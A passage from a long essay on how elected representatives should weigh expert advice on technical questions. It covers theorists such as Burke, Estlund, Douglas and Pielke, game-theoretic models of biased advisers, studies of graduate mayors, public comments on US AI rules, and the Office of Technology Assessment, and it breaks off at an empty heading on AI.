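Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) explains why Burke did not draw this line. He treated interests as objective facts, few and mostly economic, that belonged to trades and places more than to people. Birmingham elected no members, but Burke thought Bristol's members represented it because both cities shared the trading interest. If he was right, what is good for a city is almost a technical question that a wise elite can answer. Most people now think that citizens have many interests, define these for themselves and sometimes change their minds. On that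 view, a representative has to ask a town whether it would prefer cheaper water or fewer cancers, because she can't calculate the answer.

Pitkin thought a representative should use her judgement in the voters' interest, but owes them a good explanation if she is often at odds with their wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge suggests that voters should put most of their effort into choosing someone who already wants what they want, and afterwards ask her to explain herself, instead of relying on the threat of punishment. This approach suits technical questions, since few voters could tell a good vote on a solvent from a bad one. It also means voters need to know a candidate's aims as well as her attitude to science.

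Explanations don't always persuade constituents. Burke went against the wishes of his constituents in Bristol, notably on trade with Ireland. By 1780 he clearly could not win there again, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

### Why knowing more does not give anyone the right to decide

A person may know better than everyone else what should be done and still have no right to make them do it. A doctor may be certain that her neighbour would live longer if he stopped smoking, but she has no right to lock up his cigarettes. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. It would be an example of this fallacy to conclude that toxicologists should set the limit because they understand the solvent best.

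Estlund grants that some people are wiser about politics than others. But he argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. Even if educated citizens seem to make better decisions, others can reasonably suspect them of biases that nobody has yet identified.

This is a strong objection to rule by experts, but a weak one to an elected representative who believes them. Her authority comes from the election, and the toxicologist only gives her reasons to use it in a particular way. Estlund also thinks that democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to make better decisions than chance would, so he has reason to want legislators to listen to experts. His objection applies more directly when a legislature tells an agency to set whatever limit its scientists think best and says nothing about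 costs or acceptable risks, because the scientists then have to choose the aims themselves.

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of society, and politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Every citizen can then have an equal say in what matters most without learning technical subjects such as toxicology. Christiano recognised that this works only if the experts pursue the aims that citizens chose.

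Citizens' aims are also rarely precise enough to settle a technical choice. Almost everyone wants safe water at a reasonable price, but a legislature can't work out from that which limit on contaminants to choose.

| Limit, in micrograms per litre | Cancers expected over 70 years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | nothing |
| 5 | 50 | $200 million |
| 1 | 10 | $1 billion |

Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 costs $4 million for each cancer prevented. Lowering it from 5 to 1 costs another $800 million and prevents 40 more cancers, or $20 million each. A representative whose voters would pay up to $6 million to prevent a cancer should choose 5. A toxicologist can't say whether $6 million is the right amount, but the voters probably couldn't have said either before they saw the table, because people often discover what they want when they learn what it costs. Christiano's division is therefore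 easier to apply if the experts report back several times than if citizens have to settle their aims in advance.

### Whether scientists can leave the aims to others

The table depends on toxicologists being able to fill in the middle column without deciding how bad a cancer is. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot do their work without making value judgements like this. His reason was that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner's reasoning is known as the argument from *inductive risk*,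 the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis may be relevant to many decisions, which can require different standards of proof. For example, doctors giving a polio vaccine to children need stronger evidence that the batch is free of live virus than vets giving it to animals. On Jeffrey's view, the toxicologist reports the probabilities and the representative decides how high they must be for her to act.

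Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. His answer isn't very damaging, because the scientist can give a range instead, and a small error in a probability seldom changes a decision.

Heather Douglas gives a better answer in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She argues that scientists make risky choices long before they calculate any probability. Suppose a pathologist examines the livers of 50 rats that drank the solvent. Eight clearly have tumours, and another six have growths that only some pathologists would call tumours. Among 50 rats that drank clean water, two have tumours. The solvent seems to have caused 12 tumours if she counts the doubtful growths, and six if she doesn't.

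Suppose the table was based on the higher count. With the lower one, every estimate of cancers falls by half, and lowering the limit from 10 to 5 costs $8 million per cancer prevented. The representative who would pay up to $6 million now leaves the limit at 10, so the pathologist's decision about how to classify six growths has changed the law.

Douglas's example was dioxin, a toxic by-product of some industrial processes. Different groups of pathologists examined slides from the same 1978 rat study and disagreed about how many of the rats had liver tumours. In 1990, the group that worked for the paper industry found fewer rats with tumours than the earlier groups had.

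Douglas distinguishes two roles for values in science. They may help a scientist deal with uncertainty, but they must not take the place of evidence. A pathologist may let the danger of missing a carcinogen affect how much evidence she requires before she says that a growth is harmless. She must not call a growth a tumour because she dislikes the company that makes the solvent.

A defender of Jeffrey could say the pathologist should report both counts, which works well if there are only one or two such choices. But toxicologists also have to choose a breed of rat, estimate the effects of low doses from those of high ones, and convert doses for rats into doses for people. Ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 estimates, and no legislator will read them all.

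Most of those choices will make little difference, however, and a legislature or agency can settle some of the others in advance. US regulators have long published default assumptions for scientists to use in estimating cancer risks when the evidence is unclear. Those assumptions contain value judgements, but the public can see them and complain about them. Douglas has shown that facts and aims don't separate completely, and that a legislator can't take the separation for granted. But the legislator can still do much of the separating by asking the toxicologists which of their choices would have changed the answer if made differently.

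### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Toxicologists can present the same figures in different ways. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described several roles that an expert can take. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice to the policy he favours. An *honest broker* lays out a range of policies, including some he dislikes, and explains what each would probably do. A *science arbiter* answers a politician's factual questions and recommends nothing.

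An advocate might tell the legislature that the science requires a limit of 1 microgram. A broker would present the whole table, and might add that the state could buy filters for the houses near the factory. An arbiter would supply the estimate for 5 micrograms if asked.

Pielke accepted open advocacy, which democracies need. He objected to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which experts promote a policy while claiming to report the science. He also thought an expert's best role depends on the dispute. If a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so information about its path more or less settles what they should do. Information does much less to settle a dispute about abortion, because people disagree about what is at stake. The solvent dispute falls between these cases.

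Honest brokers also steer a decision through their choice of which options to list, because nobody can list every possible policy. If the broker forgets the household filters, the legislature may never consider them. Pielke recommended committees of experts with varied views for this reason. A representative can also ask which options the experts considered and dropped.

### Whether "pro-science" politics hides value choices

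Critics make much the same complaint about politicians who campaign as "pro-science". Gwen Ottinger, who teaches politics at Drexel University, wrote in Undark in 2019 that the left had turned political disputes into scientific ones, which she called the "scientization of politics". Climate campaigners, for example, argued that governments must act because emissions were warming the planet. That conclusion follows only if people owe something to future generations or to nature. When campaigners leave out this moral premise, she argued, their opponents attack the science because it is the only argument they have been given.

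Ottinger thought that electing scientists would make this worse. The candidates backed by 314 Action had campaigned for renewable energy, internet privacy and affordable health care. These are good aims, but a doctorate in chemistry doesn't qualify anyone to choose them. She would prefer politicians to say what they value. Opponents of climate policy should admit that they put present wealth ahead of future livelihoods, and supporters that they would give up some comfort now.

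When Joe Biden and Kamala Harris claimed victory in 2020, giant screens beside the stage displayed the message that the people had "chosen science". In *Was "science" on the ballot?*, Hilgartner, Hurlbut and Jasanoff (2021) denied that all of the nearly 74 million people who voted for Donald Trump had rejected science. They argued that if the election was about science at all, it was about how much authority experts should have, not whether scientific knowledge is worth having.

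Daniel Sarewitz's *The Party of Science Is Over* (The New Atlantis, 2025) gives a longer history, which includes a 1958 television debate about nuclear tests between the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Edward Teller. Pauling said that fallout from a single hydrogen bomb test would cause birth defects in 15,000 children. Teller said that no decent statistics had proved any danger. Both men openly connected their view of the evidence to their view of how to keep the peace, and the moderator told viewers that they would have to decide for themselves.

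Sarewitz thinks this honesty disappeared once Democrats began to call themselves the party of science. In 2012, 68 Nobel laureates signed a letter supporting Barack Obama. Sarewitz found that 43 of them had made political donations, but only five of those had ever given to a Republican. During the pandemic, he writes, leading scientists presented six-foot distancing and school closures as if they followed from the science alone. Research can show how the risk of infection falls with distance, but it can't determine what distance to require, much as it can't set the limit on the solvent.

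These critics are right about many slogans, but they underestimate how often the other side is wrong about the facts. A reader commenting on Ottinger's essay made this point, asking how anyone can discuss values with officials who won't admit that warming is happening. Many opponents of climate policy said that there was no problem, not that they preferred present wealth, so frankness about values would not have answered them. Politicians can also hide a value choice by denying a fact. One who calls the solvent harmless doesn't have to say how many cancers he would accept to save $1 billion.

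Sarewitz goes further than Ottinger by claiming that the truths that matter most in democratic decisions "emerge from the political arena, not the laboratory". This is true of the limit on the solvent, but not of the number of cancers, which a vote can't change. It isn't quite true of his own example either, because Pauling and Teller disagreed partly about a fact that researchers later learned more about. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from the tests in Nevada would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer in the United States. The range is very wide, and thyroid cancer is not a birth defect, but even the lowest estimate is well above zero.

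*Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026), an essay in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, takes a more balanced view. It argues that science can't choose policies, because policies create winners and losers, but that reasonable politicians should defer to it where the evidence is clear. It also cites surveys in European democracies that found that members of the public value experts' independence and credentials but disapprove of experts' involvement in policy when it goes against their own interests and values. If so, a politician who says "follow the science" about a value choice may lead people with other values to distrust the scientists as well.

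A voter can often tell a dispute about facts from a dispute about values by asking whether each side would change its mind if it accepted the other's facts. Someone who opposes a vaccine because he thinks it causes autism would need a new reason if he learned that it doesn't, while someone who thinks the state has no right to make the vaccine compulsory could accept the same fact and still object.

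### Advisers who want something different

An adviser whose aims differ from the voters' may also misreport the facts. Crawford and Sobel built the standard model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and the decision-maker can't check what he tells her. They showed that he will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies.

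In the simplest version, the right policy for the voters is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. For the solvent, 0 might be the loosest limit under consideration and 1 the strictest. The loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the right one, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The adviser knows the right policy but wants one higher by *b*, perhaps because he cares more about cancer than the voters do and less about water bills. The representative knows *b*.

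If she ignores him, she should choose 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If she defers completely, the policy is always wrong by *b*, so she loses *b*². Deferring is therefore better than ignoring him as long as *b* is below about 0.29, which is a surprisingly large difference in aims, at more than a quarter of the whole range.

If she asks him for the right policy and then decides for herself, she still can't trust any precise number he gives. Suppose *b* is 0.1. If she believes his number, he will add 0.1 to the truth. If she subtracts 0.1 to correct for this, he will add 0.2.

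She can trust vaguer advice. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", and she chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The midpoint of her two choices is 0.4, and he wants a policy 0.1 above the right one, so he will say "low" if the right policy is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. Her choices are in the middle of those two ranges, so neither of them has a reason to behave differently. Her average loss is 0.031, about three times the 0.010 she would lose by deferring. If she defers, she is always wrong by 0.1, but with the vague advice she can be wrong by as much as 0.35.

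*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the average loss as 1/(12*n*²) + (*n*² − 1)*b*²/3 when the adviser can choose among *n* messages, where *n* is at least 2. He can use *n* messages credibly only if *b* is below 1/(2*n*(*n* − 1)), which is 0.25 for two messages and 0.083 for three.

| Adviser's bias (*b*) | Ignore him | Defer to him | Listen, then decide |
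|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

*Average losses. With a bias of 0.3 the adviser can tell her nothing credible, so listening is the same as ignoring him.*

In this model, listening and then deciding is never better than both alternatives. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision-maker should hand the decision to a better-informed agent rather than ask for advice, unless their conflict is large compared with her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, because an agent who expects a veto proposes what she will accept, which reveals less of what he knows.

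Capping the agent's choices works better. If *b* is 0.1 and she lets him choose any policy up to 0.9, her loss falls from 0.010 to about 0.0087. Legislatures do something similar when they let an agency set a limit but specify in law how strict it can be.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the representative knows the adviser's bias, so it does not imply that legislators should let lobbyists decide their votes. If she thinks the bias is 0.1 and it is 0.4, her loss from deferring is 0.16, nearly twice her loss from ignoring him. This is why Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests is useful.

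The model also assumes that she can't check anything. Real legislators can ask for the slides of the rats' livers and send them to another pathologist. An adviser who expects to testify again next year has a reputation to protect. And the model measures only how far the policy is from the correct one, so it doesn't address Estlund's question about who has the right to choose the policy.

People are also more honest than the model predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a worker knew which of four situations had arisen and a manager did not. They wanted the same project in three of the situations and opposite projects in the fourth. The manager could ask for advice or let the worker choose, and could also rule out some projects.

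In the laboratory, workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's, and distorted it mainly when they didn't, so their advice was more informative than simpler theories predicted. Managers often kept the decision for themselves, which was more sensible than it would have been in Crawford and Sobel's model. When they did delegate, they ruled out more projects if a conflict was more likely. A legislator shouldn't expect quite so much honesty from a company with a valuable product to protect, because it has much more to gain from lying than a laboratory volunteer does.

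An adviser's bias can also change with circumstances. Jain and Roy consider a spending agency that wants a larger budget than the treasury does, especially when the economy looks strong. After an optimistic public forecast, the agency has more reason to exaggerate how well it could use the money, so the treasury learns less from the agency's advice. In their model, the best forecast is sometimes deliberately vague, though a real treasury would have many other reasons to want a precise one.

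### A second adviser with the opposite bias

The representative can do much better if she also hears from someone who leans the other way. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two advisers who both know the truth, the second of whom speaks after hearing the first.

Suppose the first adviser wants a policy 0.1 lower than the right one and the second wants one 0.1 higher. If the right policy is 0.5, the first would like 0.4 and the second 0.6. The representative follows the first adviser unless the second asks for a policy at least 0.2 above the first one's figure, in which case she follows the second.

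If the first adviser truthfully says 0.5, the second can accept this or demand at least 0.7. He has no reason to object, because 0.5 and 0.7 are both 0.1 away from what he wants. If the first adviser says 0.45 instead, the second can demand 0.65, which he much prefers. That is further from what the first adviser wants than 0.5, so he does better to tell the truth.

This works whenever the right policy is below 0.8. Above that, the second adviser's demands would exceed the top of the range, so the representative chooses 0.9. Her average loss is about 0.0007, a fifteenth of what she would lose by deferring to either adviser alone. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that the representative can learn the whole truth if the advisers may also rebut each other.

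Krishna and Morgan found that when two advisers are biased in the same direction, a representative does just as well by listening only to the less biased one. So a committee that has already heard one toxicologist from the solvent industry gains little protection against bias by inviting another. The second may still catch the first one's honest mistakes, which the model leaves out. Advisers with opposite biases don't help either if both are so extreme that neither would reveal anything when consulted alone.

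These results are a good argument for hearings in which each side calls its own experts. The social scientist Herbert Simon, whom Sarewitz quotes, thought that handing a highly controversial question to experts cannot settle it, and that the best we may manage is such an adversary proceeding, with laypeople as the judges. But in the model, both advisers know the truth. If one is an expert and the other is a confident impostor, the representative learns much less from their disagreement and must again judge which of them to trust.

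### Who supplied evidence on US rules for AI

Federal agencies hear from biased advisers whenever they propose a rule, because anyone may submit a comment and the agency must consider it. Tran and colleagues' November 2026 study of 2,664 comments on AI found little sign of *information capture*, in which companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical information.

In comments of equal length, trade associations, civil society groups, government bodies and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, and government bodies cited more than three times as many government documents. Businesses relied mainly on websites.

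Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited about three times as much law as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may be dividing the work, with a firm submitting an informal comment while its association makes the legal case. If so, comparing businesses with everyone else makes industry as a whole look less prepared than it is.

A commenter who cites many sources may still not be independent, because commenters can cite themselves. More than half of the 779 commenters did so at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. In Tran and colleagues' figures, universities had written about 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, although the researchers write in their discussion that businesses refer to their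 own research most often. When businesses cited their own research, though, nearly two-thirds of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

Using Pielke's terms, Tran and colleagues call businesses issue advocates and civil society groups honest brokers, because the civil society groups cited every type of source more than businesses did. But an honest broker lays out several policies, and citing more sources does not show that a group did this. A campaign group can cite laws, studies and government reports that all support the one policy it wants. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment endorsed.

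Companies may still capture regulators by lobbying, testifying to Congress, talking to journalists and paying for research, and a company that does these things well may not need to write a careful comment. Comments may also have little effect on rules. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love looked at 854 federal rules and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

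When a company says its own model is safe but gives no evidence, an official can't check the claim the way she can check a source cited in a comment. If she has to take the company's word for it, she is in the same position as the representative whose adviser says only "low" or "high". This is another reason to require companies to disclose their test results.

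## Whether politicians who know more decide better

If a representative's own knowledge matters little, places run by educated politicians should do about as well as places run by others. Most researchers testing this have looked at degrees, because official records list them, and very few have looked at science degrees. *How Do the Educated Govern* calls the evidence on what highly educated politicians achieve "scarce and conflicting".

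Comparing places doesn't show whether better-educated politicians decide better, because the places that elect them differ in other ways. In Brazil in 2000 and 2004, municipalities where a graduate ran for mayor had about four times as many people as the rest and were about a quarter richer per head. If they also had better schools, the mayor might not be the reason.

### The close-election comparison

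Researchers deal with this by studying close elections in which only one of the top two candidates had a degree. They compare places where the graduate barely won with places where the graduate barely lost. Rain on election day or a late news story could have changed the result, so the two groups of places should be alike on average. If they later differ, the likely reason is who won.

This method is called regression discontinuity. Researchers plot an outcome, such as deaths, against the graduate's margin of victory and look for a jump where the margin passes zero. Few elections are decided by a handful of votes, so researchers usually include elections with wider margins and fit a line or curve on each side of zero. The size of the jump then depends partly on which line or curve they choose. As a check, they can look for a jump in outcomes from before the election or the crisis, when there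 shouldn't be one.

### Mayors with a scientific background

Dos Passos and Cubillos (2023), in *When Science Strikes Back*, came closest to testing scientific knowledge itself. They found 98 Brazilian municipalities where one of the top two candidates for mayor in 2016 had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and had worked in one of those fields for at least six months. Engineers were the most common, and the study did not count doctors. All 98 winners had the same level of schooling, so the study compared kinds of education rather than amounts.

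Municipalities where the scientific candidate narrowly won had 103 fewer COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 than those where that candidate narrowly lost.

This effect is implausibly large, since the average municipality in the sample had only 87 deaths per 100,000. The estimate comes from just 35 municipalities, so a few bad outbreaks could have produced it. Across all 98, places with a scientific mayor had slightly more deaths than the others (95 per 100,000 against 80), a difference that could easily be luck. The researchers also couldn't find the degrees of more than half the candidates they considered, and used a machine-learning model to guess them.

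Dos Passos and Cubillos think the scientific mayors saved lives by taking more precautions, such as requiring masks. They estimate that these mayors adopted 2.19 more measures than the others. But the other mayors in close races adopted 3.92 on average, so the estimate implies a total of about 6.1 measures for the scientific mayors, when the survey asked about only five.

The Brazilian study doesn't conclude that the country needs more scientists in office, and suggests that giving politicians easier access to research might work as well. It also cites Goodwin's 2015 study of British MPs, which found no robust link between scientific training and votes on scientific issues.

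### Graduate mayors in Italy

The Italian evidence is much better. Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini (2025), in *The Demographic Impact of Leadership*, studied 2,545 municipalities where only one of the top two candidates for mayor had a degree. They measured excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier years. Unlike official COVID-19 counts, this measure doesn't depend on how much testing each place did.

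From March 11 to May 5, 2020, municipalities where the graduate had narrowly won had about 60 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than those where the graduate had narrowly lost, a reduction of about 65%. There was no such gap in the first six weeks of the year, before the epidemic, which suggests that the two groups were alike.

The typical town in the sample has about 3,000 people, so 60 deaths per 100,000 means about two deaths there. The margin of error is also wide, from about 4 to about 116 fewer deaths per 100,000.

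Mattioli and colleagues found no statistically significant effect in the second wave, from autumn 2020 to the following spring. They think this is because national and regional governments had taken over by then, so mayors had less to decide. If so, a mayor's abilities matter most when no one has yet told mayors what to do. That is plausible, but the second-wave estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the first wave.

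The study has no data on what the graduate mayors did differently, though Italian mayors could close public spaces, restrict movement and tell residents how to avoid infection. Mattioli and colleagues still calculate that Italy would have had 20,000 fewer excess deaths, nearly half the first wave's toll, if its mayors without degrees had been like the graduates. That calculation extrapolates an uncertain effect from closely fought races, mostly in small towns, to the whole country.

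### Graduate mayors in ordinary times

Bastos and Sánchez (2024), in *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics*, studied the four-year terms that followed 3,480 Brazilian mayoral elections in 2000 and 2004. Mayors with degrees spent about as much as the others, but moved nearly 1% of the budget from transport to planning. Classes in their schools had about one pupil fewer, out of nearly 28, but pupils were no less likely to drop out or fall behind.

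Some results were worse under graduates. Income per head was about 5% lower in the last year of the term, and about 8% more small children had diarrhoea. Bastos and Sánchez conclude that the graduates allocated money inefficiently.

Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion. They did not show that spending less on transport caused the fall in income, and the fall is only weakly significant. Their main results contain 74 estimates. If graduate mayors had made no difference, about seven would have passed the loosest test of significance by luck, and ten did. Only the cut in transport passed the strictest test. The safer conclusion is that graduate mayors did no better than the others. Voters don't seem to have thought graduates did better either, since they were no more likely to be re-elected.

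### Educated national leaders

To study the effect of national leaders, economists have used deaths in office instead of close elections. A president's death from a heart attack is usually unrelated to the economy, so a change in growth afterwards may show what the president was contributing.

Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, applied this idea to data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004 and concluded that growth is higher under more educated leaders. According to a 2011 blog post of the same name, growth fell by 0.71 percentage points after the loss of a leader with a postgraduate qualification, such as a doctorate or a law degree, and by 0.05 points after the death of a leader without one. For a country growing at 3% a year, 0.71 points is nearly a quarter of its growth.

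A leader's education isn't random, even if the timing of the leader's death is. Countries that choose leaders with doctorates may differ from others in ways that make a sudden change of leader more disruptive.

Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu found in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016) that politicians with college degrees did not produce faster growth or pass more bills, and were no less likely to be corrupt. They used data on national leaders, close elections to the US House of Representatives, and anti-corruption audits of Brazilian towns that the government picked by lottery.

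The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a college degree is a much lower bar than a postgraduate one. Mattioli and colleagues add that Carnes and Lupu measured performance in routine times, when education may matter less than in a crisis. But Besley and colleagues found an effect on economic growth, which isn't a measure of crisis management, so the distinction between routine times and crises can't explain the whole difference.

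### What a degree may stand in for

Even a reliable difference between graduates and others would not show that the graduates' knowledge caused it. Graduates tend to come from richer families and to know more people in government. Many were also capable and persistent before they enrolled, which is partly why employers look for degrees even when the job doesn't use what graduates studied.

The close-election method makes the places alike but not the politicians. Marshall (2024), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, points out that it can even make the politicians differ more. If voters like degrees, a graduate who narrowly beats a non-graduate probably has some other weakness that lost them votes. Marshall calls these offsetting traits *compensating differentials*.

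Suppose a degree helps a politician run a town as much as ten years' experience in local government does, and voters value the two equally. If a graduate and a non-graduate nearly tie in an election and are otherwise alike, the non-graduate must have about ten more years of experience. They would run the town equally well, so a researcher comparing them might wrongly conclude that degrees are useless. If the non-graduate had instead made up the votes through charm, which does nothing for the town, the comparison would have shown the degree's value.

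This may have happened in Brazil. Bastos and Sánchez suggest that they were comparing two skilled groups, one that had learned its skills at college and another that had learned them elsewhere.

The same problem affects the Italian study. Mattioli and colleagues repeated their analysis, excluding in turn the races in which the two candidates also differed in gender, age, experience, ideology or populism. The effect remained each time. But Marshall argues that candidates in close races who look alike on every recorded trait probably differ on unrecorded ones. Mattioli and colleagues largely accept this, and treat a degree as a sign of broader qualities such as good judgement under uncertainty.

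One of those qualities could be respect for science. Mattioli and colleagues cite research showing that better-educated people are more willing to be vaccinated and that education protects against the spread of anti-scientific scepticism on social media. Nobody measured why graduate mayors saved lives. If it was because they believed the epidemiologists sooner, the Italian result supports Crease, but if it was because they understood exponential growth, the result counts against him.

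*Seeing Like a District* agrees that close elections do not isolate one trait from the rest. This doesn't matter for some purposes, because a town that elects a graduate gets all of that person's traits together. A party deciding whether to recruit more graduates would want to know how they perform overall. But a voter who already knows two candidates' records and opinions wants to know how much extra weight to give a degree, which these studies can't show.

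### What knowledge can cost

Knowledge may also make a representative worse at part of the job. The political scientists Miguel Pereira and Patrik Öhberg tested this in two experiments with Swedish politicians, most of them local councillors.

In the first, 1,669 politicians said which of five subjects (healthcare, education, immigration, social welfare and housing) they knew most and least about. Each politician later read an imaginary appeal from a group of voters about one of those two subjects, chosen at random. The voters always took the opposite side from the politician, so disagreement alone could not explain any difference.

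Politicians who read about their best subject agreed less that the voters understood its complexities (by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, or about 10% of the average answer) and that they had based their opinion on facts (by 0.35 points, or about 13%). They were also slightly less willing to believe that most voters shared the group's view, though this effect appeared only among politicians with a college degree.

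In the second experiment, some of 1,143 politicians spent two minutes describing a time when their expertise was useful, while the rest described how they first became interested in politics. Those who wrote about their expertise reported slightly fewer doubts about their own decisions, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. They were not significantly more likely to say that paying attention to certain ideas is a waste of time.

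These effects are modest, and the politicians rated their own expertise. A politician who knows a subject well may also be right that a group of voters doesn't understand it. If the voters think a harmless chemical is dangerous, she should discount their view of the chemistry. But the Swedish appeals mixed facts with aims. The healthcare appeal, for instance, cited equality when asking politicians to support or oppose a ban on companies running hospitals. A health economist may know what such a ban would do to waiting times but be too quick to dismiss voters who care more about equality than she does.

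The experiments did not test whether knowledgeable politicians also discount other experts. If they do, that would be a more serious problem on technical questions.

### Whether members of Congress need to understand AI

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the US House, has a computer science degree but has said that members don't have to be specialists to make laws about AI. In a 2023 essay for the *New York Times*, he proposed a dedicated agency staffed by experts, which could act faster than Congress and correct mistakes more easily.

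Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, has put more emphasis on learning the subject. He said in 2023 that politicians had to agree on the dangers before they regulated, and that this required a deep understanding of AI. He also said he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the main danger was not evil robots with lasers for eyes. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, also thought he needed to understand the subject, and began a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies.

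Obernolte is right that a member needs some technical understanding. Someone who thinks the danger is killer robots will ask witnesses about them, and may never ask who checks a company's safety tests. But asking good questions requires much less training than a master's degree.

A specialist member is more useful to colleagues than to the voters who elected her. In the earlier example, an expert on five of 100 technical questions gained little from her own knowledge. But if 20 members were each expert on a different five, they would cover all 100, and other members could ask the one who knew the subject. A specialist also tends to want similar things to colleagues in her party, so she has less reason than a lobbyist to mislead them.

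Legislatures already work partly like this. In a 2010 survey of Swedish members of parliament, 53% said they had a very good chance of influencing their party's position within their own area of expertise, compared with 9% in other areas.

This is a good argument for having some scientists and engineers in a legislature, but a weaker one for preferring one in any particular race, unless the legislature has nobody else who knows the field. Lieu and Obernolte led a House task force on AI in 2024, with 12 members from each party. It produced 89 recommendations after consulting more than 100 outside experts, so even the members who knew the subject best did not rely only on what they already knew.

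### The Office of Technology Assessment

A legislature can also employ experts to advise its members. In the early 1970s Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to do this. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw it. By the time it closed, the OTA had about 200 staff and a budget of a little over $20 million a year, and it had published about 750 studies.

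A study usually began with a request from a congressional committee. If the board approved, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the matter, commissioned papers and sent drafts to reviewers. The final report explained the evidence and set out several policies Congress might choose, with their likely effects, without recommending one. This role is very close to what Pielke later called an honest broker.

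In 1983 the OTA reviewed research on lie detectors. It found some evidence that they worked in investigations of specific crimes, but very little that they worked for screening employees in general. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them for screening. Members could accept the finding without learning how a polygraph works, but they still had to decide for themselves how to balance workers' privacy against employers' fear of theft. They made exceptions for some security firms and drug companies.

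The OTA also had weaknesses. A full study often took between one and two years, so the vote might be over before it was finished. Some Republicans thought the agency leaned towards the Democrats, especially after it questioned in reports in the 1980s whether President Ronald Reagan's proposed missile defences could protect the population. Those doubts weren't in themselves evidence of bias, but the OTA served both parties and needed both to trust it.

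Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. They stopped funding the OTA, which closed in September 1995. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, was very enthusiastic about science and technology, and thought members could talk to scientists themselves. Amo Houghton, a Republican who had run the glassmaker Corning, fought to keep the office open. Rush Holt, a Democrat and physicist, later tried several times to revive it.

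Gingrich's case shows why respect for science has to include support for the institutions that produce findings. He liked scientists and listened to them. But when members of Congress choose their own scientists, each party can find some who agree with it, and nobody has the job of checking whether their views are typical.

### What replaced it

Several bodies now do parts of the OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes short reports on almost every subject before Congress. It is quick, but it mostly summarizes existing research. The National Academies produce thorough studies, which usually take more than a year. Fellowship programmes place scientists and technologists in congressional offices, generally for about a year, so many leave soon after learning how Congress works.

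The nearest replacement for the OTA is inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency where Kristin Hook once advised Congress on science. The GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The team writes long assessments as well as two-page explanations of new technologies, which are short enough that a busy member might read them. In 2019, after a study requested by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of recreating the OTA.

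Following that advice would not require a new agency, but the GAO and the Congressional Research Service had both shrunk. The GAO went from about 5,300 employees in 1979 to about 3,000 in 2015. Congressional staff, who have to turn the experts' reports into questions and amendments, are mostly young, and many leave within a few years for better-paid jobs, some in lobbying.

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, surveyed senior staff for its 2017 report *State of the Congress*. Of those surveyed, 81% said that access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with the access they had. People in most jobs would like more help than they get, so this gap alone doesn't prove that Congress decides badly. But staff who can't get a neutral answer in time will often ask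 a lobbyist instead.

### Closing the gap on AI

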